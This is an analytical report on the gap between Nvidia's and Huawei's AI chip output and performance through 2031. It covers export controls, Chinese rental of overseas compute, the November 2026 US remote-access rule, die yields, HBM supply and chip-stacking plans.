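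On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That revenue can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because spread over 600,000 H200s it would come to $4,000 each, a small fraction of any plausible price.

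Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips that they can still buy. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, from Reuters, reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference, priced at about $11,400 each. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. For these three buyers, that would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. The 3 million ordered is twice Huawei's annual output by number, but it is a poor guide to how much computing power will arrive.

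### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. Until November 2026, American rules treated such rentals differently from chip exports. In guidance dated 31 May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reaffirmed that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, wherever the chips are going. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because it did not send the user any goods, software or technology.

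Some of the rented clusters are large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance was to use about 36,000 of Aolani Cloud's Blackwell chips in Malaysia. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals total roughly 130,000 H100e, a seventh of Huawei's 2026 output.

Much of the total is hidden because cloud companies don't disclose their customers. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in the Malaysian state of Johor holds 584,000 H100e, but lists the chips' owner as unknown. If Chinese companies rented all of it, the campus would account for more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate of their total overseas rental.

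*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates a lower limit of 670,000 H100e and an upper limit of 9 million. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power leaves 16 million. Removing what the leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowers that to 9 million. The lower limit comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported.

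The upper limit is all the computing power that the world's cloud companies could rent out, so China could reach it only if nobody else rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, provided the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million allows for undiscovered deals, which seems reasonable in a business this opaque. Even the lower figure would add over 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies own.

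Chinese companies can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the same data centre, so their distance from the engineers hardly matters. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

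### The American rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has now moved to close this route. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the exporter knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. BIS will decide applications case by case.

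The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the number of chips a data centre can offer these customers without a licence:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three racks are just under the limit and four exceed it. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are roughly 50 times the limit. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

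Exporters have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator can't or won't say, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which matters to ByteDance and online retailers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. No such licence is needed if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

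The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Shipments already under way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA reports that the bureau's guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have often reserved capacity for five to seven years, so many existing contracts will need permission long before they end.

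Two legal questions could change how much the rule achieves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now maintains that the older controls already covered data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power, and advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's statements about past deals open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

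If the rule ended all rental above the threshold, and ChinaTalk's estimates are right, the computing power available to Chinese companies would fall by more than a third, from 2.8 million H100e to about 1.8 million. The number and speed of Huawei's chips would not change. Small-scale rental would remain legal but could not replace the loss, because keeping a million H100e without licences would require spreading it over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres.

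## Why the two gaps can move apart

In 2026 the two gaps moved in opposite directions. Huawei's chip count grew faster than Nvidia's, so the quantity gap narrowed. But the average Nvidia chip became much faster while the average Ascend chip became slightly slower, and the gap in total computing power widened.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.6 times | 3.9 times |
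| Average computing power per chip | about 3.3 times | 6.6 times |
| Total computing power | about 19 times | 26 times |

The 2025 performance figures are rough because they rest on press reports, cited by McGuire, that four fifths of Nvidia's chips that year were Blackwells and the rest were Hoppers. Counting a Blackwell as 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) and a Hopper as 1, Nvidia's average is 2.2 H100e per chip, compared with 0.66 for Huawei.

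The two gaps can move apart because different things limit how many chips China can make and how advanced they are, a designer can give up some performance to make more chips, and Nvidia's chips keep improving regardless of what happens in China.

### Money buys wafers faster than density

A company that wants more chips can build another factory and fill it with machines it already knows how to run. China has spent heavily on this. CSIS puts public funding for the chip programme that began in 2014 at about $150 billion. Mueller writes in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the latest state chip fund, launched in May 2024, has $47 billion.

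Sales now help pay for expansion too. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times its level a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The company's chief executive credited new capacity and high memory prices. SMIC raised its capacity by 20,300 8-inch wafers a month between the second and third quarters and still ran its factories at 97.3% of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Most of the new capacity is probably for mature processes, but it equals about 9,000 12-inch wafers a month, twice what Huawei needs for all its Ascend 950s.

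Transistor density improves far more slowly. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor for SemiAnalysis and measured its standard cells, the small repeated blocks from which designers build logic. Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC cut cell height and transistor gate spacing by 9.5% each, which fits about 22% more cells into the same area. Phones with N+2 chips went on sale in 2023 and those with N+3 chips in 2025. By comparison, analysts expected CXMT to increase its HBM wafers sixfold in 2026 alone.

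SMIC got some of this density from space-saving techniques that it can't repeat indefinitely. Current in a modern transistor flows through thin upright fins of silicon. Early designs had three or four fins per transistor, while N+3 has two, which saves area but weakens the current. SMIC also moved the electrical contact for each gate from beside the transistor to directly above it. TSMC's N6 process reaches about the same density without moving the contact.

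A factory can make up for slow multipatterning by buying more DUV machines, but more machines do almost nothing to make the pattern on each wafer finer.

### Smaller dies, more chips

Huawei's move from two 665 mm² logic dies in the 910C to two of 400 mm² in the 950 shows how a designer can trade one gap against the other. Tom's Hardware gives measurements of 21.32 by 31.22 mm for the compute die of the 910B, which is the same size as the 910C's. At the defect density used earlier for SMIC, 0.26 per square centimetre, one wafer gives:

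| | 910C | 950 | 950 relative to 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 | 1.8 times |
| Yield | 18% | 35% | 2.0 times |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 | 3.6 times |
| Working silicon per wafer (mm²) | 9,400 | 20,200 | 2.1 times |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 7 | 25 | 3.6 times |
| TPP per chip | 12,032 | 8,000 | 0.66 times |
| TPP per wafer | 85,000 | 202,000 | 2.4 times |

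Half of the gain in working dies comes from fitting more of them on the wafer, and half from losing fewer to defects. Each chip is a third weaker by total processing performance (TPP), but the wafer yields more than three times as many working chips and 2.4 times as much computing power. Someone who looked only at the chip's specifications would see the drop in performance and miss the increase in output.

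How good a bargain this is depends on the process. With other defect densities, the same change of design gives:

| Defects per cm² | Working dies per wafer, 950 relative to 910C | TPP per wafer, 950 relative to 910C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.26 | 3.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 6.7 times | 4.5 times |

If Huawei's manufacturing process produced no defects, choosing the smaller 950 die would make each chip a third weaker and yield only 20% more computing power per wafer. About half of that gain would come from the 950's better performance per square millimetre rather than its smaller size. This helps to explain why Nvidia, which uses TSMC's mature processes, keeps its dies close to the largest printable size.

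Huawei could also trade quantity for sophistication by putting four of the new dies in each package instead of two. It would then make half as many chips from the same wafers, each about twice as fast. Total computing power would stay the same apart from packaging losses, which would probably grow. Epoch AI points out that a larger package offers more chances for something to go wrong and wastes more good silicon when it does.

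Smaller dies save wafers but not memory, and Huawei is shorter of memory than of wafers. A 950DT with two 665 mm² dies, at the same performance per square millimetre, would have 66% more computing power and could use the same HBM stacks. So the smaller die looks like the wrong choice for a chip that needs scarce HBM. It makes more sense for the 950PR, which uses the same die with more plentiful memory and accounts for 70% of the 950s that Huawei expects to make in 2026. Making all the 950s with the larger dies would take about 15,700 wafers a month instead of 4,400. SMIC has that much advanced capacity in total, but perhaps not on N+3.

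### What the weaker chip says about SMIC

The 950's lower TPP leads McGuire to suspect that SMIC is struggling to make advanced AI chips, and the yield calculation partly supports this. Huawei gains a lot from smaller dies only if defects are common, and a designer with access to TSMC would have had much less reason to shrink its dies. Huawei's choice of a 400 mm² die is therefore evidence that large dies yield badly at SMIC.

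The 950's smaller die is weaker evidence that Huawei can't make many chips, because companies use smaller dies to make more chips. The 950 also has about 10% more total processing performance (TPP) per square millimetre than the 910C, so the silicon has not got worse.

Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, which also exceeds McGuire's main forecast of 400,000 and a million. McGuire's second, deliberately aggressive forecast was 800,000 and two million. The 2025 figure is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because Huawei still had TSMC's dies and Korean memory. The 2026 figure is better evidence, since it includes 1.07 million 950s that depend on SMIC for their logic, although most of that number comes from a report of Huawei's plans and not from a count of finished chips.

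China can make many chips despite poor yields if Huawei or the state absorbs the losses. TechInsights thinks China might keep developing N+3 out of national pride, even without commercial success. McGuire would then be right about the cost and quality of the chips, even as their number keeps rising.

### Nvidia's yearly improvements

The sophistication gap also grows when Huawei's chips improve, if Nvidia's improve faster:

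next year's gap = this year's gap × Nvidia's improvement ÷ Huawei's improvement

Nvidia's Rubin chip is 2.6 times as fast as the B300 in 4-bit arithmetic for training, so Nvidia's lead over Huawei's 950 grows from 6.75 times to 17.5 times. Even if Huawei had doubled its flagship's speed in the same period, the lead would have grown to 8.75 times.

The sophistication gap widened between 2025 and 2026 mostly because Nvidia's average chip improved from about 2.2 to 3.9 H100e. Huawei's average fell from 0.66 to 0.59, but even if it had stayed at 0.66, the gap would have reached 5.9 times rather than 6.6. To keep the gap at its 2025 level of 3.3 times, Huawei would have had to make its average chip 77% faster in one year while also nearly doubling production.

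Epoch AI lists three standard ways to make a chip faster: denser transistors, larger dies and more dies in each package. Nvidia can use all three, and their effects multiply. Its Rubin chip also moves the circuits for outside connections onto separate dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic on the main dies. Nvidia benefits from its suppliers' progress too. Memory bandwidth per chip rose from 8 terabytes a second in Blackwell to 22 in Rubin.

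Huawei can get little more computing power from increased density, so it has to put more silicon into each chip. That uses more wafers and lowers yields, so Huawei tends to make fewer chips as it makes them more sophisticated. Nvidia faces a milder version of this problem because a denser process gives it more computing power from the same area of silicon.

### From a shortage of memory to a shortage of performance

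Epoch AI has worked out how the causes of China's shortfall could change between 2026 and 2028. The calculation starts from the 200-fold gap for Ascends with Chinese HBM alone, not the 26-fold gap for Huawei's whole output, and divides it into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total computing power |
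|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The total gap halves between 2026 and 2028, but the part due to memory supply shrinks while the part due to chip performance grows. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, the 2026 gap would fall from 200 times to 2.7 times, but the 2028 gap would still be 9 times. Memory remains a slightly larger factor than performance in 2028.

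In Epoch AI's projection, the memory gap narrows mainly because CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026, and loses fewer of them to defects. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM will fall from 52% to 44%. But it expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall too, from 75% to 65%, as other Chinese designers compete for it.

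Much of the 73-fold gap comes from timing. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM is a quarter of what it would be without CXMT's gradual expansion and the five-month production delay. If CXMT's slow start limits Huawei to 145,000 finished 950DTs with Chinese memory, the memory gap becomes about 120 times and the total gap about 330 times.

Computing power per gigabyte differs from performance per chip because chips hold different amounts of memory. In 2026 a typical Nvidia chip holds about three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DT, so the 200-fold gap, counted in chips, is about 25 times in quantity and 8 times in sophistication. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions for 2028, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is about 9.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 960, which implies a quantity gap of around 10. By this count the quantity gap still narrows a great deal, but the sophistication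 gap grows only from about 8 to between 9 and 10.

The steeper rise per gigabyte, from 2.7 to 9, partly reflects Nvidia's plan to put less memory in each chip so that it can make more chips. According to early reports, the Rubin Ultra would have 1 terabyte of HBM. Nvidia has since considered versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, because memory is scarce and expensive for American companies too, and Epoch AI assumes 256. With 1 terabyte per chip, four times Epoch AI's assumption, Nvidia could finish only a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply, and its lead in total computing power would be about 25 times instead of 100. The chip's speed is also uncertain, and Epoch AI expects it to be between one and two times Rubin's 4-bit speed.

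Memory bandwidth follows the same pattern. In 2026 Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so the 71-fold gap in total bandwidth is entirely due to the shortage of memory. In 2028 Nvidia's chips have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei's, but the gap in total bandwidth narrows to 32-fold.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese production or hold it back?

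CSIS argues that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up China's move to its own chips and tools. For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. The controls gave buyers their own reason to switch, because they feared losing access to foreign supplies. Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

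Nvidia's Huang made a similar argument about AI chips in *‘I take full responsibility’*, his statement to members of Congress on 1 December 2026. He said that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". The Chinese newspaper Global Times calls the same process a virtuous cycle, in which a growing market brings in revenue that companies spend on research. SMIC spent $258 million on research and development in the third quarter, about 8% of its revenue.

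Sales in China fit this account. According to IDC's figures in Baptista and Pan, Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose by almost 90%. The total number of chips sold grew by about 5%, so Chinese chips mostly replaced Nvidia's. Huawei's share rose from about 16% to 28%. If Nvidia's sales had stayed at the previous year's level and every other company had sold as many chips as it actually did, Huawei's share would have reached only about 22%. Around half of its gain in share therefore came from the fall in Nvidia's sales and would not show up in a count of what Chinese factories produce.

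Rising revenue is also a poor measure of progress in AI processors. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC beat its third-quarter forecast because of demand for AI-related chips, but the examples its co-chief executive gave were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. CXMT owes much of its growth to a worldwide memory shortage that has little to do with export controls.

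Beijing, like Washington, has been keeping Nvidia out of China. McGuire thought in 2025 that Beijing was refusing the weaker H20 mainly to bargain for approval of a better chip. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing restricted that too, according to an August 2026 Nvidia filing cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Beijing's restrictions weaken Huang's argument that American sales would make China dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that China will build its own chip industry anyway and that sales only help it in the meantime. He has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

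The evidence that controls hold China back is strongest on quality. Even CSIS accepts that the tool restrictions have, in the near term, kept Chinese factories from going beyond 7 nm. STEEL Team and colleagues compare SMIC's N+3 process with TSMC's N6, which has similar density but was developed with free access to Western equipment. SMIC reached that density only through much heavier multipatterning, and its process is more expensive and less mature. Huawei's history supports the same conclusion. It was one of the first two customers for TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020, but its 2025 phone processor is made on a 7 nm-class process.

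Low density is only part of the disadvantage, because Huawei's processor also uses more energy for the same work. An efficiency core in one of Apple's phone chips does 20% more integer work than the Huawei processor's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's designs account for some of the difference, but its chips are also made on newer TSMC processes that run at lower voltages.

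Both sides can be right, because they measure different things. The controls have raised the share of China's AI chips that come from Chinese companies and given Chinese toolmakers more customers, but they have also made each chip worse than it would otherwise be. Their effect on the number of chips is harder to judge. Without them, Huawei could still have its dies made in Taiwan and buy Korean memory, so it could probably make more and better chips, though it would have to compete with Nvidia in China. SMIC would have fewer orders for advanced chips, so the controls can help China's foundries while hurting its chip designers.

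The two sides are also often talking about different controls. Huang's argument concerns sales of finished AI chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was talking about chipmaking equipment when he told the Senate in June 2026 that controls were crucial to America's lead. A government could let China buy more chips and still refuse it the equipment. That would take customers from Huawei without helping SMIC make denser transistors, but it would also give China the computing power that the chip controls are meant to deny it.

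How long the quality gap will last is a separate dispute. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue from economic history that export controls rarely stop technology from spreading and that any performance gap they create is unlikely to last long. But their Chinese examples now look weak. They cite plans to ship Chinese HBM3 by 2026, but as of late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. They also call the 910C the best domestically produced Chinese chip, although many 910Cs contain foreign dies and memory.

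The longer-term case depends on whether the money and customers that the controls bring to Chinese companies lead to better lithography. So far Chinese toolmakers have gained most in etching and depositing thin films, where they supply 40% of the Chinese market, and CSIS thinks these gains are probably in equipment for mature processes. It also cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine, partly from second-hand components of older ASML models. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

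## Where each gap is heading to 2031

Huawei and Nvidia publish the expected speeds of chips they have not yet made, so anyone can project the sophistication gap from those figures. The quantity gap is harder to project because it depends on factories whose owners publish much less.

### Huawei's faster schedule

Huawei's roadmap of September 2025 had a single Ascend 960 arriving at the end of 2027 with twice the speed of the 950. A year later the company split the 960 into two chips and moved both forward. The 960DT is now due three quarters early and the 960PR one quarter early. Tom's Hardware lists the new specifications, which the table sets beside Nvidia's next chips:

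| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | End of 2026 | – | 35,000 | 288 | 22 |
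| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 or 2028 | – | 38,000 | 256 | 31 |

Huawei marks the 980's figures as preliminary, and those for the Rubin Ultra are Epoch AI's central estimates. Nvidia's 4-bit speeds are for training, and Rubin reaches 50,000 TFLOPS in inference.

Two well-known projections put the gap at about 17-fold in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 compares Rubin's 4-bit training speed with the Ascend 950's. McGuire forecast a 17-fold lead in total processing performance (TPP) by the second half of 2027. He counted the older 910C as Huawei's best chip and probably used Rubin's inference speed, which gives Rubin 16.6 times the 910C's TPP. The two projections therefore agree partly by coincidence.

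The new schedule changes the picture for most of 2027:

| From | Huawei's fastest chip | Nvidia's fastest chip | Gap at 4 bits | Gap at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 950DT | Rubin | 17.5 times | 17.5 times |
| First quarter of 2027 | 960DT | Rubin | 8.8 times | 8.8 times |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 960PR | Rubin | 4.4 times | 8.8 times |
| 2028 | 970 | Rubin Ultra | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |

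(The last column assumes that Nvidia's chips run half as fast at 8 bits as in 4-bit training. Against Rubin's inference speed, the 960PR trails by 6.3 times at 4 bits.)

Going by launch dates, the gap peaks when Rubin arrives and halves within months, but Huawei already can't fill its orders for the 950DT. The last row also leaves out Feynman, Nvidia's planned 2028 generation, because its speed is unknown.

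Much of Huawei's improvement is confined to 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic. Between the 950 and the 970, 4-bit speed rises sevenfold but 8-bit speed only 3.6-fold. According to Lockwood, the original roadmap's 8-bit target for the 970 was 4,000 TFLOPS, so the new target is 10% lower. Customers whose models work well in FP4 will get far more from the new plan than those who need 8 bits for training.

Even the 3.6-fold gain will be hard to achieve. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on SMIC's N+3 process and the 970 to move to N+4, which is only about 20% denser. Huawei would have to get the remaining threefold gain from something other than density. If it all came from more silicon, each 970 would need about 2,400 mm² of logic, equal to six dies of the size used in the two-die 950. One wafer would then supply 8 chips instead of 25.

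A week after Huawei announced the new schedule, Somala and Bye still expected the company to remain around four years behind until 2030. The specifications are mostly consistent with this estimate. At 4 bits, the 970 will be slightly faster than the B300, a 2025 chip, which puts it three years behind, but at 8 bits it will still be slower. The 980, due in 2029, will be slower than Rubin is in 2026.

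### The memory behind the 960DT

Memory bandwidth improves faster than arithmetic speed on Huawei's roadmap. The 960DT should have more bandwidth than the B300, and Rubin should have 2.3 times the bandwidth of the 960DT, compared with 5.5 times that of the 950DT.

Memory may be the least certain part of the plan. Eight 12-layer stacks of HBM3E would hold 288 gigabytes and supply about 9.8 terabytes a second, almost exactly what the 960DT needs. Huawei has not said what memory it will use, and CXMT was only starting to make HBM3E in late 2026. CXMT decided to go ahead despite poor yields because of China's memory shortage, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026).

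The 960DT also uses three times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, but is only twice as fast. With the same supply of HBM, Huawei could make a third as many chips, with two thirds as much total computing power. This would widen the quantity gap by more than it narrowed the sophistication gap.

The 960PR avoids this problem. It has 12.5 gigabytes a second of bandwidth for every gigabyte of memory, the same ratio as the 950PR, which suggests it will use the same kind of slower, more plentiful memory.

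### Nvidia's next chips

TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* says Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap scheduled Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. In July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the new rack for Rubin Ultra, had slipped to 2028 because a circuit board at its centre was hard to manufacture, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. But *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that Huang did not address the reported delay.

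The delay would barely change the gap between individual chips, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that Rubin Ultra will be only 9% faster than Rubin. Feynman matters more to that gap because Epoch AI expects it to stack two layers of logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. That would put more than 500 million transistors over each square millimetre, compared with 137 million for an Ascend on N+4, and Nvidia's lead in density would grow from two times to nearly four. The lead would be somewhat smaller if Nvidia made one of the layers on an older process, as AMD does in its MI450X.

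TSMC also plans larger packages. Its biggest in 2026 has 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die, and it aims for 14 times in 2028. Nvidia could then put more of these stacked dies side by side in each chip.

### LogicFolding

Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, because SMIC can't make transistors much smaller. Huawei's He Tingbo presented it at an engineering conference in May 2026 as part of the "Tau scaling law", under which Huawei (2026) proposes to reduce the time chips take to move and process data instead of shrinking transistors.

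LogicFolding splits a block of circuits between two stacked dies. Hybrid bonding joins the dies by fusing copper pads on one directly to pads on the other. This allows far more connections in the same area than the solder bumps in an HBM stack, which is essential when signals within a single block have to cross between dies.

A signal that once crossed the die can now travel a short vertical distance instead. The slowest path on a chip limits its clock speed, so shortening that path lets the whole chip run faster, or do the same work at a lower voltage. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the small circuits that keep signals from slowing down over long distances.

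Huawei chose its Kirin phone processors for autumn 2026 as the first chips with LogicFolding. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the last two figures describe different settings. The power saving compares the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts with the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. The power a circuit uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed and the square of its voltage, so these settings alone account for nearly the whole saving:

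(2.5 ÷ 2.75) × (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.61, or 39% less power

LogicFolding still deserves credit if, as Huawei says, the new chip performs as well at the lower settings. But a customer can't have the full power saving and the higher clock speed at once.

#### Density to 2031

Huawei's density figures for phone chips rise from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026 and 292 million in 2030. Two full layers would reach at most 310 million, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei may spend those years folding more of each chip. The projection then jumps to 400 million in 2031, which Huawei equates with a 1.4 nm process. Reaching that density would take a third layer, denser cells or both.

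Epoch AI counts 113 million for N+3, while Huawei counts 155 million. If the ratio between their counts is the same in 2031, Huawei's 400 million would be about 290 million on Epoch AI's scale, well short of what Epoch AI expects from Feynman in 2028. The transistors would still be 5 nm-class or 7 nm-class, so Epoch AI expects the chip to use more power and cost more than a true 1.4 nm chip.

#### Yield and heat

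Both layers of a stack have to work. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it can't pair good dies with good dies, so the stack's yield is the square of a single die's yield. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone processors would work, but only about 1% of stacked 800 mm² dies would.

At the 35% yield calculated earlier for a die the size of the Ascend 950's, only 12% of stacks would work. Two wafers that could have produced 100 separate working dies would instead produce about 17 working stacks, containing about 35 dies. Stacking would waste about two thirds of the working dies, before any losses in bonding. Huawei could avoid much of this waste by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, but placing dies individually is slower, and Epoch AI believes LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers.

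Heat is another reason to start with phones. Two active layers give off up to twice as much heat over the same footprint, and heat from one has to escape through the other. That is easier to manage in a phone processor, which draws perhaps 10 watts, than in an Ascend, which draws hundreds. Even in the Kirin chip, Huawei folds only the most critical parts.

Stacking logic also makes it harder to supply the chip with data. Doubling the length of each side of a die quadruples its area but only doubles the total length of its edges, where the memory connections are. A second layer of logic adds computing power without adding any edge length. Huawei plans to eventually stack memory on the logic too, so that data can cross the whole face of the die.

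#### When it reaches Ascend chips

Epoch AI expects the 990, in 2030, to be the first Ascend with LogicFolding. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reports that the earlier 970 and 980 will use the "Tao architecture". That doesn't necessarily mean stacking will arrive before the 990, because the Tau programme covers more than stacking.

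China is better placed for chip stacking than for lithography. It has a large packaging industry, and its memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. The export controls don't cover most bonding machines. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines for bonding individual dies, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year. The controls do cover many tools for making vertical wires through silicon, which Huawei would need for stacks of three or more layers.

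### Advanced wafers

The most ambitious published target for quantity is for wafers. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) describes a plan to raise China's output of 7 nm-class and 5 nm-class chips from under 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. The target covers SMIC, Hua Hong and several companies linked to Huawei.

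The starting point is disputed. Patel and colleagues put SMIC at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect 80,000 in 2027. On those figures, 100,000 for the whole country looks achievable, but starting from 20,000 it would require a fivefold expansion. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* also cites a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers for all Chinese processes at 28 nm and below, which would leave much less for 7 nm.

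Equipment shortages may slow the expansion. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so those machines might not form working production lines in 2026. He now expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity from 2027 until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times.

Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, the toolmaker it created, has raised $2.8 billion. Two other companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines, some for processes beyond 10 nm. Pilot lines are used to prove a process and produce few wafers, so the spending is better evidence of Huawei's intentions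 than of its output in the next year or two.

If China reached 100,000 wafers a month and used them all for Ascend 950s, it could make 24 million chips a year at the yields assumed earlier. That would be 12 million H100-equivalents, about half of Nvidia's 2026 output. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives the same monthly wafer figure for TSMC's 2nm process alone, which is several generations ahead of China's.

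### Chinese lithography machines

China needs lithography machines to build these lines, and in July 2026 it began producing a more capable type, immersion DUV. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identifies the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

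Immersion machines hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. In air, the numerical aperture can't exceed 1, so a dry DUV machine can't print a half-pitch below about 48 nm in one exposure, compared with 36 nm for the immersion machines that SMIC uses. The new platform that SMEE, another Shanghai company, showed in November is a dry machine, so it does not fill the same need.

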